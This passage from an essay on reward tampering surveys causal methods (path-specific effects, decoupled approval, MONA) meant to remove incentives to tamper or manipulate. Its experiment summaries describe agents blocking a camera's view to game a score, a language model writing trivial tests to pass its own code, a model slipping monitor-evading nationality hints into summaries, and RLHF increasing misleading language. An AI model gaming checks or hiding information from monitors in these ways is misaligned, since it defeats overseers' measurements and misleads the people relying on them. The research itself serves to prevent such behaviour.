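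Armstrong's example is an AI system that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. He counts it as wireheading if the system rewrites the reward counter, threatens the people who decide the reward, sets every barometer in the world to a high reading, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. But he thinks it isn't wireheading if the system raises the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. Nobody wanted that result, and it could be a disaster, but the system has changed the whole atmosphere and not just a small channel for measuring it.

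If the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, pumping air into it is no longer wireheading, so some cases in between must be ambiguous. A commenter replied that optimisation wouldn't produce these cases. An agent with one simple goal would build small domes, an agent with another would build a single enormous one, and no reasonably simple goal in between would lead an agent to build middle-sized domes. A small change in the goal can make the best plan jump from one extreme to the other.

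Costs have a larger effect than this reply implies. Suppose that ten barometers stand within a circle of five metres' radius, and that every dome needs a pump that costs as much as 100 square metres of dome. Ten domes with a radius of one metre have a total surface of about 63 square metres, so with their ten pumps they cost as much as 1,063 square metres of dome. One dome over the whole group has a surface of about 157 square metres, so with its pump it costs as much as 257. An agent that wants high readings at low cost will build the larger dome. With enough barometers in a city, the same reasoning could favour covering the whole city with one dome.

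Still, the commenter was right to look at what the agent wants. An agent that wants high readings would build its domes wherever the barometers were, while one that wants high pressure would build in the same place even if someone moved the barometers. This difference is more informative than the size of the dome, but it depends on the agent's aims, which an observer might find hard to establish.

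The requirement that the channel be narrow fits a barometer, which is far smaller than the atmosphere, but it doesn't clearly fit the two running examples. A camera is not far smaller than an object on a shelf, yet editing its image is still tampering, and a grader is much larger than a two-page proof. Armstrong says only that the channel is smaller "in some sense", which might mean that it carries less detail than its target, as a single mark carries less than a proof. Forging the mark would then count as tampering, but an author can also manipulate the grader's whole judgement, which is hardly a narrow channel.

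Armstrong's other examples show that deciding what counts as wireheading takes a lot of judgement. He doesn't normally count teaching to the test, because drilling pupils in skills and facts is what teachers do anyway. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets forever instead of finishing the race. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading either, since hitting targets is a large part of the game. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent found a similar trick in a city-building game, where the score summarises taxes, population and much else.

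### Is tampering whatever the designer dislikes?

If whether something counts as tampering depends on what someone wanted, "tampering" may seem like only a name for behaviour that the designer dislikes. In the comments on the earlier post, Everitt asked Armstrong whether wireheading depends on an observer's stance, as some philosophers think agency does. Armstrong replied that the two are analogous to some extent.

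But facts can depend on purposes without depending on anyone's likes and dislikes. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2009) argues that a tool or machine can malfunction only if it has a function that someone intended, so a world without minds would contain no malfunctions. Yet if a driver presses the brake pedal and the car doesn't slow down, the brakes have malfunctioned, whatever anyone thinks. Debt, one of Baker's many other examples, also couldn't exist in a world without minds, but a borrower can't get out of debt by taking a different view of it.

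On Baker's definition, a thing malfunctions when it fails to perform an intended function that it is physically possible to perform. The failure must also happen when a competent operator tries to use the thing for that function, in conditions for which it was designed. A car that has run out of petrol hasn't malfunctioned, because nobody designed it to run without petrol. Nor has a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old, because a two-year-old isn't a competent operator.

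The same holds for tampering once the purpose of the measurement is fixed. An owner may hate the report "missing", but that doesn't mean it resulted from tampering. She may also dislike what the agent does on the way to the shelf, such as knocking over a vase, without having any complaint about the camera. People sometimes welcome tampering, too. A school might be delighted by forged exam results, but they would still be forged relative to what the exam board set out to measure.

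Baker makes the stronger claim that functions and malfunctions are part of the world, not just of how we talk. The reply to the objection needs only the weaker claim that, given what a measurement is for, people can be mistaken about whether someone tampered with it. Vague cases don't defeat the reply. Baker accepts that there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that isn't a hammer, but people can still tell when a hammer has lost its head.

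The comparison is weaker when we have to find out what the purpose was. Most people know what brakes are for, and a driver can't redefine their purpose after a crash, but the intentions behind a measurement may be private or half-formed. An examiner who resents a clever but honest answer could claim that she never meant candidates to raise their marks that way, and there might be no record to check her claim against. The objection therefore has some force against designers who describe their intentions only after seeing the result.

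### Cases that nobody imagined

Designers could avoid that suspicion by stating their intentions in advance, but they can't foresee everything an agent might do. Everitt and colleagues' formal model represents the intended-RF conditions as a set of state-action pairs. A board with twenty open squares, an agent, one diamond, two identical rocks and two switches has 930,240 such pairs, if the agent and the pieces all occupy different squares and the agent can move in four directions. Nobody goes through them one by one, so if people intend only what they have thought about, the definition leaves nearly all of them unclassified.

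But people can mean to exclude things that never crossed their minds. Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reproduces a note in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines being asked to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person who asked protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether that person must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he made the request. Evidently he need not have, and his protest is still fair.

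The camera's owner is in the same position if she has never thought about photographs. She set up the camera to find out whether the object was on the shelf, and a photograph defeats that purpose, so she can truthfully say she didn't mean it. Similarly, the designers of the board need only a short rule about the user and the switches to sort all 930,240 pairs.

Such rules are harder to write outside a gridworld. Everitt and colleagues say that the intended-RF conditions typically include the agent not tampering with the function's source code or with the feedback that trains it. This is circular as part of a definition of tampering. In the gridworld they avoid the circularity by naming particular squares, and a designer in the real world would likewise have to describe the forbidden influences without using the word "tampering". She may get them wrong, as CAISI's evaluators did when their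 instructions barred a model from source code that they later decided it should be free to read. A written rule is evidence of what its writers intended, but the purpose behind it can show that they wrote it badly.

Sometimes the purpose doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the agent paints the object bright orange so that the program will recognise it more easily. The report "in place" becomes more reliable, and the object is where it should be, but its colour has changed. The owner may have no view about this when the agent paints it, and her earlier wishes need not imply one. Wittgenstein says we don't know the exact boundaries of the word "game" because nobody has drawn any. He adds that we can draw one for a special purpose, but that the word is usable without it. If the owner now decides against paint, she is drawing a boundary. Later agents who crossed it would be tampering,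 but the first agent didn't go against any intention she had at the time.

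## Rewarding only the effect that runs along permitted paths

An owner who has decided which paths an agent may use still has to reward only the effect that runs along them, and she can't work out that effect from the reading alone. A mark of 9 may come from a good proof, a flattered grader or some of each. We could tell how much of the rise came through mastery for the student who both studied and memorised leaked answers, because every hour added a fixed number of points. But influences often combine in more complicated ways. Statisticians have a general method for working out how much of an effect travels along chosen paths, and AI researchers have used it to design rewards that leave out the rest.

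### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions come from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let $Y_x$ be the value that an outcome $Y$ would take if someone set $X$ to $x$, and let $x^*$ be a reference value, such as "no treatment". The *total effect* of $x$ includes everything that follows from the change, by whatever path:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

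In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The amount of aspirin a patient takes, $M$, may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. There are two ways to ask what the drug does apart from the aspirin.

The *controlled direct effect* compares treated with untreated patients when everyone takes the same prescribed amount $m$:

$$\mathrm{CDE}_m = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,m}].$$

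The *natural direct effect* is what happens if each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,M_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug he would take no aspirin. His controlled direct effect is positive if we set $m$ to a normal dose. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the controlled effects with and without it. A manufacturer who hopes to eliminate the headache needs the natural effect, because patients will still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons.

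The *natural indirect effect* reverses the arrangement. Patients don't get the drug, but each takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,M_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing variables blocks only the paths that run through them and can't block a direct arrow from the drug to the disease. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and that Pearl renamed it.

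Pearl then extends the idea to any set of paths. We choose the arrows in the causal graph along which a change may travel. Each variable responds to the new values of its causes through the chosen arrows, and to their reference values through all the others. The *path-specific effect* of $x$ is the total effect of $x$ in this altered model. A variable can therefore pass its new value along one arrow and its reference value along another, which is impossible if the variable is held fixed.

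### Flattering a grader

Suppose a grader's mark depends on the quality $Q$ of a proof and on how much the author flatters her, $F$:

$$Y = Q + F + 0.1\,QF.$$

The last term means that flattery has a larger effect when the proof is better, perhaps because a grader in a good mood is more generous about things she already likes. The author's action affects both $Q$ and $F$, and each has an arrow into $Y$. At the baseline, the proof has quality 5 and there is no flattery, so the mark is 5. The author can revise the proof in two ways:

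| Action | Quality | Flattery | Mark | Mark with flattery held at its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering revision | 6 | 2 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Honest revision | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The flattering revision raises the mark by 4.2. If only the change in quality reached the grader, the mark would rise from 5 to 6, so the effect through quality is 1. If only the flattery reached her, the mark would be $5 + 2 + 1 = 8$, so the effect through flattery is 3. These two effects add up to 4, and the remaining 0.2 arises only when quality and flattery change together.

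Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which accounts for the missing part. With quality as the intermediate variable, the indirect effect is 1. Removing the flattery from the revised proof lowers the mark from 9.2 to 6, so the direct effect of the reverse change is $-3.2$ and the total effect is $1 - (-3.2) = 4.2$. Flattery therefore adds 3 points to the old proof's mark and 3.2 to the revised proof's. Without the interaction term, both figures would be 2 and the parts would add up exactly.

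A designer who wants to choose between actions doesn't need the parts to add up. An author who maximises the mark will pick the flattering revision, which gets 9.2, over the honest one, which gets 7. If the reward is instead the mark that each revision would have earned with flattery at its baseline, she will pick the honest revision, which still gets 7, over the flattering one, which now gets 6. This reward neither credits nor penalises her for flattery.

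### Delicate states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a method for training AI systems. In one example, a system recommends articles and earns reward for clicks. It can get more clicks by finding what users like or by making their tastes more predictable. Rewarding it for encouraging the right tastes would require someone to write down which tastes are right.

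They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid rewarding it, as with the price of an asset that a trader could manipulate. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to its political consequences. Finally, a reward may be unenforceable, and this reason applies directly to tampering. If an agent alters the program that computes its reward, the altered program may no longer penalize the change.

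The method removes any incentive to influence the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues take their definition of this incentive from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ when, under every optimal way of acting, the expected reward would change if $X$ alone behaved as if the agent had acted differently. In the flattery example, the flattering revision is best for an author who maximises her mark. If she made that revision but the flattery alone stayed at its level in the honest revision, her mark would fall from 9.2 to 6, so she has an instrumental control incentive over flattery.

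As with instrumental goals, an agent can have such an incentive only over variables on a causal path from its decision to its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that no test based on the graph alone can be sharper, because wherever such a path exists, the incentive arises for some numerical values in the model, though it may not for others.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the world into a delicate part $Z$ and a *robust* part $S$, and cut the path through $Z$ in the model that they use to compute the reward. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

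$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right],$$

where $U$ is its total reward, $\pi$ is how it expects to act later, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the delicate state would have been if the agent had taken a *baseline action* $\bar a$. (The path-specific effect itself also subtracts the expected reward from the baseline action, but that amount is the same for every $a$ and doesn't affect the choice.) The agent's actions can still change the real delicate state. The reward simply ignores the change.

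To compute the reward, a designer has to say how the delicate state would have developed under the baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- **Policy baseline.** Choose a trusted way of acting and simulate what the delicate state would have done if the agent had acted that way. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
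- **State baseline.** Use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself.
- **Fixed state.** Assume that the delicate state stays as it is now, which works if it normally changes little.

Whichever method the designer uses, the assumed value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. Otherwise, the agent could gain by influencing it.

### The ice cream and the river

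In the paper's first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short way. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also scored each agent with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which gave the ordinary agent −1. For the path-specific agent, they computed the reward as if the person stayed where he was. The short way then stays blocked in the calculation even if the agent barges, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1 on both rewards.

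When they made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, it occasionally barged by accident and then took the short way, since it had no reason to ignore a clear path. Its average reward rose to 1.43 and its corrected score fell to 0.9. They say people often want this behavior, because the agent adapts to changes in the world without trying to bring them about. The agent would also leave the person in the river, since the reward gives it no reason to help him.

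The agent avoids deliberate barging here only because barging wastes a move. If the long way had two lanes with the same reward, and an agent in one lane would knock the person into the river, the path-specific agent would be indifferent between the lanes.

### A recommender that changes its users

The second experiment uses a simulated news service by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, neural networks recommend articles to a sample of users, who click with a probability that depends on their preferences. Users who click turn up more often. The simulation assumes that users also become more interested in whatever topics they see. Each network learns to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection gives an advantage to networks that make their users more predictable.

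Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they considered it fine to win loyalty with good service. When they scored the networks for selection, they replaced the users' current preferences with baseline ones. They tried all three kinds of baseline: the users' initial preferences, preferences that moved slightly towards each user's favourite topic at every step, and preferences simulated under random recommendations.

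Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps, each with a different random seed, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The networks still predicted clicks about as well, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves networks to different users so that they don't benefit from the changes they cause, did worse in the end. It slowed learning and drift at first, but later made the networks more accurate, and the drift increased.

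Even random recommendations caused some drift in users' tastes, because any article makes users more interested in its topic. An accurate recommender causes more drift, because it keeps showing people what they already like. Removing the incentive to change people's tastes therefore doesn't stop a system from changing them as a by-product of recommending accurately.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. One example of harm can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. They think the program that computes a reward might be stable if designers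 can isolate it, and that political opinions might be stable because people already hear arguments from many sides. The experiment gave its simulated readers unstable tastes, so it shows what happens when the assumption fails but doesn't measure how often it fails for real readers.

An alternative is to penalise the agent for any change in users' preferences relative to a baseline. Ward and colleagues point out that this gives the agent an incentive to stop users from developing new interests on their own, since those count as changes. A path-specific agent has no such incentive, but it does nothing to prevent echo chambers, which can form without anyone trying to create them.

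### Two ways to take tampering out of a reward

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals against tampering are special cases of their method. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed one of these, *decoupled approval*, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor scores how much she approves of an action, considering its long-term consequences, but the agent may be able to corrupt the score before it arrives. In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and learns from the score for that action. In decoupled approval, it draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the score affects only how likely it is to choose the action it asked about.

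For example, suppose the supervisor gives 1 for doing the work and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to whatever score is being sent. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose it uses decoupled approval and starts by choosing each action half the time. When it asks about working, it has pressed the button half the time, so the average score is $1 + 5 = 6$. When it asks about pressing, the average is $0 + 5 = 5$. The button adds 5 to both averages, so working still scores higher and the agent learns to work.

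Uesato and colleagues prove, for one version of the method, that if tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about, the average update is exactly what it would have been without tampering. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering. In a simulated 3D environment built to study the problem, ordinary agents tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did the task well.

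Some obvious kinds of tampering violate this assumption. Suppose pressing the button raises only the supervisor's score for pressing it, as a successful argument in favour of buttons might. Asking about pressing then yields 5 on average and asking about working yields 1, so the agent learns to press. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the mechanism that produces the reward is the delicate state, and the baseline is another draw from the agent's own policy.

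The other proposal is the *counterfactual reward function* of Everitt and colleagues, who also defined tampering by what the designers intended. The agent earns reward according to the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a baseline policy, so its changes to the actual reward function don't affect how much it earns.

On the board with rocks, diamonds and two switches, the agent's behavior depends on the choice of baseline policy. The switches start out wrong, and visiting the user corrects them. If the baseline is to stand still, the designers compute the reward with the switches in the wrong positions. The agent gains nothing by stepping on a switch, but it earns 2 per step for bringing two rocks to the goal area and has no reason to visit the user. If the baseline is to visit the user first, the agent earns 1 for the diamond and loses 2 for the rocks. Both baselines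 remove the incentive to tamper, but only the second produces the behavior the designers want, and they have to know that the baseline should include the user's correction.

*Agent Incentives* suggests a related design that rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original tastes. The recommender then gains nothing by changing those tastes. But the model has to predict what users would have clicked on with their original tastes. If its designers train it on the clicks of users who have already read a long series of recommendations, its predictions will reflect the changed tastes.

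### When experiments can't reveal the effect

Rewarding only the permitted part of an effect requires knowing how large that part is. In the flattery example, researchers could measure it by varying quality and flattery separately, as long as no hidden factor affected more than one of the variables. In other cases, no experiment can measure it, however large. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which cases these are.

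One of their examples is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and the drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients got only the antibiotics they would have received without it. We have to let the pneumonia that AZT causes affect survival directly, but set the antibiotics according to the pneumonia the patient would have had without AZT.

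A simplified version of their proof shows why a trial can't answer this. Suppose there are two populations with these proportions of patients:

| When the patient gets pneumonia | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only with AZT | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only without AZT | 1/3 | none |
| With or without AZT | none | 1/3 |
| Never | none | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of patients get pneumonia with AZT and one-third without it. Ignoring the drug's other effects, suppose that doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and that patients die if and only if they have pneumonia and don't get antibiotics. Every trial will give the same results in both populations, because each patient either gets AZT or doesn't. But in the situation we asked about, the patients who die are those who get pneumonia only with AZT, because they have pneumonia but don't get antibiotics.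 They make up two-thirds of the first population and one-third of the second.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it has to tell one story along one path and a different story along another. A variable other than the cause is a recanting witness if three things are true:

1. A permitted path leads from the cause to the variable.
2. A permitted path leads from the variable to the outcome.
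3. A blocked path also leads from the variable to the outcome.

They prove that experiments cannot in general determine the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness. If there is none, and each variable's hidden causes affect only that variable, experiments can determine the effect. In linear models, experiments can determine it even with a recanting witness.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but reverse its condition. They write that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable, and they omit the requirement that the path from the cause to the variable be a permitted one. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the condition as the original does, that identification requires there to be no such variable. Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion still holds because they give the right sort of example, the robust state one step after the agent's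 action. That state affects later rewards both directly, which is permitted, and through the delicate state, which is not.

For the recommender, the witness could be how often a user visits the site. A good recommendation brings her back more often, which leads to more clicks. More visits also give the site more chances to change her tastes, which also leads to more clicks. To count only the first effect, we would have to know how often the same user would have visited with the recommendation and without it.

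Designers can get around this in a simulation, where they can rerun the same user with the same random numbers and a different recommendation, but the answer then depends on how realistic the simulated user is. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead restates questions about paths so that future randomised trials could test them. It proves that this approach stays closely tied to the older definitions except when there is a recanting witness, so it doesn't recover the missing quantity in those cases.

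### Which paths to cut

The mathematics works for any set of paths the designer chooses, but the choice can cause problems even in the camera example. Suppose the camera's owner rewards an agent when the program reports "in place", and treats the room light as delicate because she worries about selective lighting. If the baseline is a dark room, she computes the reward as if the light were off. The program then gives no verdict whatever is on the shelf, so the agent has no reason to put the object there. If the baseline is a lit room, the agent earns its reward by putting the object in place, but it has no reason to switch on the light, so the owner may get a month of black images.

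If the owner leaves the path through the light open, the agent has a reason to switch the light on, but also a reason to leave it off when the object is missing and a "missing" report would lower its reward. Honest and selective lighting both use the path from the lamp to the image, so the owner can't block one by cutting that path without also blocking the other. She would do better to put the lamp on a timer and use the lit baseline. The agent would then have no influence on the lamp, and the reward would match what the camera shows.

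Farquhar and colleagues say that drawing the graph is a challenge because it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. They also say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. In their recommender example, someone who worries about compulsive use of news sites might also treat loyalty as delicate, and the same calculation would then give the networks no credit for bringing users back.

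### Later tests and extensions

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tested the method on two small games in which one player can mislead another. During training, the researchers removed the arrow that runs from the first player's decision to the second player's. In one game, about a war, the first player was then rewarded only for what it gained directly from its own decision, and it learned the honest policy. The games are simple enough to draw in full, and the researchers knew exactly which arrow carried the deception.

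*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea inside a language model. It estimates how strongly one part of the text influences another, subtracts the influence that runs through an intermediate part, and rewards the model when the remaining influence follows a sensible order. The method is meant to make reasoning coherent and does not address tampering. Its estimate only roughly approximates a causal effect, because it is based on how the model's scores respond to very small changes.

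*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a graph for language models that learn from human preferences. In it, the model's response affects surface features, such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, and these affect the predicted rating. Some rankings of language models already adjust for length for this reason. The graph has no path from the response to what people truly prefer, so it represents a pure case of gaming. Cutting the path through surface features would leave nothing to reward, so a designer would first have to add the path by which a response can really be better.

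A larger set of experiments limits how far into the future an agent's incentives reach. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, plus a supervisor's judgement of how useful that step will be later. They prove that such an agent has an instrumental control incentive over its current state and rewards but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick now that would raise its reward several steps later, even if the supervisor would never notice it.

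One of their tests is a small game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. It can push a box in front of the camera to block its view, then score with both boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the agent trained with MONA did not. The test was favourable to MONA because the supervisor's judgements came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the judgements, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but they could still find a planning distance at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

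In another experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, however easy they were. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

The third test shows that a blocked path can easily reopen. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality in the summary in ways the monitor didn't catch, and MONA prevented this. But the hints came back when the researchers based the reward for the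 summary on the result a frozen copy of the decision-maker got from it, instead of on the supervisor's judgement. The model now hinted at nationality through how positive or negative the summary sounded. The reward depended on the outcome again, so the model could gain by influencing it.

MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the supervisor's judgement in the current step, for instance by making her believe that an action will turn out well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest combining MONA with methods that help people judge single steps. Designers can't just remove the path through the supervisor's judgement, because the agent learns what she wants through it.

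## Explaining and persuading a grader

A grader is harder to protect from tampering than a camera. The camera's owner can cut the arrow from the photograph while keeping the one from the object. But clear explanation and misleading rhetoric both change *Wording* and affect the mark through the grader's *Judgement*, so an examination board can't block one without blocking the other.

### Splitting up the grader's judgement

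We could try drawing the grader's thinking in more detail by replacing *Judgement* with three variables: what she has understood of the argument, how much she likes the author's tone, and how tired she is. We could then permit the path through understanding and block the other two. An author who pads a weak proof to forty pages, hoping she will stop checking, would gain nothing from her fatigue.

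But these variables affect one another. A tired grader, for example, understands less. If following the argument also makes her like the author, her understanding becomes a recanting witness, a variable that carries both permitted and forbidden influence, and in general no experiment can measure the permitted part of the effect. Blocking tone also discards any information she could get from an honest author's confidence.

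A more serious problem is that people can also mislead a grader through her understanding. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give a simple example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about recent crashes. The stories are true and you think about them, but you end up with a false idea of the risk.

A large set of experiments suggests that much persuasion works this way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours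 researching them.

The researchers then limited an AI system to the message length and writing speed of the debaters. Its advantage disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. In the finer graph, most of the lost persuasion seems to have run through what people thought they had learned.

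Along that path, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers randomized the speed limit but not the accuracy of the claims, so this part of the evidence is only correlational.

Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or the number of claims may itself impress people. An examination board would welcome the first effect and might want to block the third, but all three would pass through a box labelled "what the grader has learned".

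Someone also has to choose the boxes, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it is hard to draw clean boundaries between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system that affects them. The system may not use those concepts, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it has that effect. Researchers have found some familiar concepts inside trained systems. For example, some activity in an agent that plays capture-the-flag corresponds to the status of the flag. But a grader's respect for an author is harder to define than the status of a flag, and translating between a system's concepts and ours could prove infeasible.

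### Proposed marks of manipulation

If we can't separate the paths, perhaps we can recognise manipulation in some other way. Philosophers usually describe it as pressure, trickery or influence that bypasses reason, according to a survey by Noggle. Carroll and colleagues draw on that survey and organise the definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives and harm don't help much with a grader. Every author has an incentive to influence her, and it's hard to say who is harmed, because a grader who passes a bad proof may be content while the university admits the wrong student.

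Influence is covert to the degree that the person doesn't know how someone is trying to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues report that Susser and colleagues treat covertness as the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, because people can't consent to influence they don't notice and may fail to resist it. The idea is still common. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often working covertly, by hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting weaknesses to get past deliberate scrutiny.

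Good page layout can help a grader find a gap in an argument without her noticing the layout's effect. Flattery can work even when it is obvious. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. But a grader can recognize flattery, not welcome it, and still give the author an extra point. She wasn't persuaded, because she didn't assent, and it would be odd to say she was coerced when nobody threatened her or restricted her choices.

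In an online discussion of recommender systems, a reader questioned whether "covert" is a coherent category. Anything could appeal to the biases and emotions of the wrong person, the reader argued, so any way of sorting covert from open influence would be subjective or depend on arbitrary social norms. A researcher replied that a recommender may end up using covert means without aiming to, because they are the easiest way to get reward and nobody trained it to avoid them.

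The reader then suggested comparing a person to a bacterium, whose membrane has channels that let some things in. Influence through the channels would be acceptable, and influence that pierces the membrane would be manipulation. The researcher had used "covert" to mean roughly "bypassing rational deliberation", and said it was hard to define a person's membrane so that covert messages bypass it and other messages don't, since both arrive through the eyes and ears.

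The reader was right that the same sentence can inform one grader and mislead another. This doesn't make the category subjective. Peanuts are harmless to most people and dangerous to some, and doctors can find out who is at risk. But nobody can list covert messages without knowing who will read them.

**Bypassing deliberation.** Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body give most smokers no new information and work largely through disgust, yet few people would confidently call them manipulative. Carroll and colleagues also mention organ donation, where far more people register as donors when registration is the default, because changing a default takes effort. Some call this manipulation and others consider it a benefit. Someone writing a proof might print the doubtful step in red, which draws the grader's eye before she has deliberated and makes her more likely to find a mistake.

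The stories about plane crashes show that the mark also misses cases. They mislead people by giving them something to deliberate about.

**Intent.** An honest author intends to change the grader's mind and get a higher mark, so intending to influence her can't itself be wrong. An intention to deceive is more specific, since on the usual account a deceiver means to cause a belief he thinks is false. But an author who has fooled himself can mislead a grader without intending to deceive her. The philosopher Baron thinks recklessness is enough for manipulation, so someone who pursues an aim without caring how he achieves it counts as a manipulator.

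Intent is also hard to establish in AI systems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, given the system's values and its model of the world. Language models rarely have a separate list of values or a model of the world that anyone can read. But if the definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system that misleads someone once while trying actions at random would count as a manipulator.

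**Indifference to truth.** *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies language models that make statements without regard for their truth. It compares models before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers got the top rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including weasel words, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression. On questions about politics, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

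Indifference to truth may explain why such language spreads, but it doesn't make a particular explanation manipulative. A student who cares only about his mark may write a careful proof because careful proofs get good marks. A debater may argue soundly for a side she doesn't believe. Conversely, a mathematician who is certain of a theorem may invent a reference to convince a sceptical referee because he cares about the truth.

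### Comparing right and wrong work

All of these criteria require us to know what the author was thinking or what happened in the grader's mind. An examination board could more simply ask whether a technique raises the grade of wrong work as much as that of right work.

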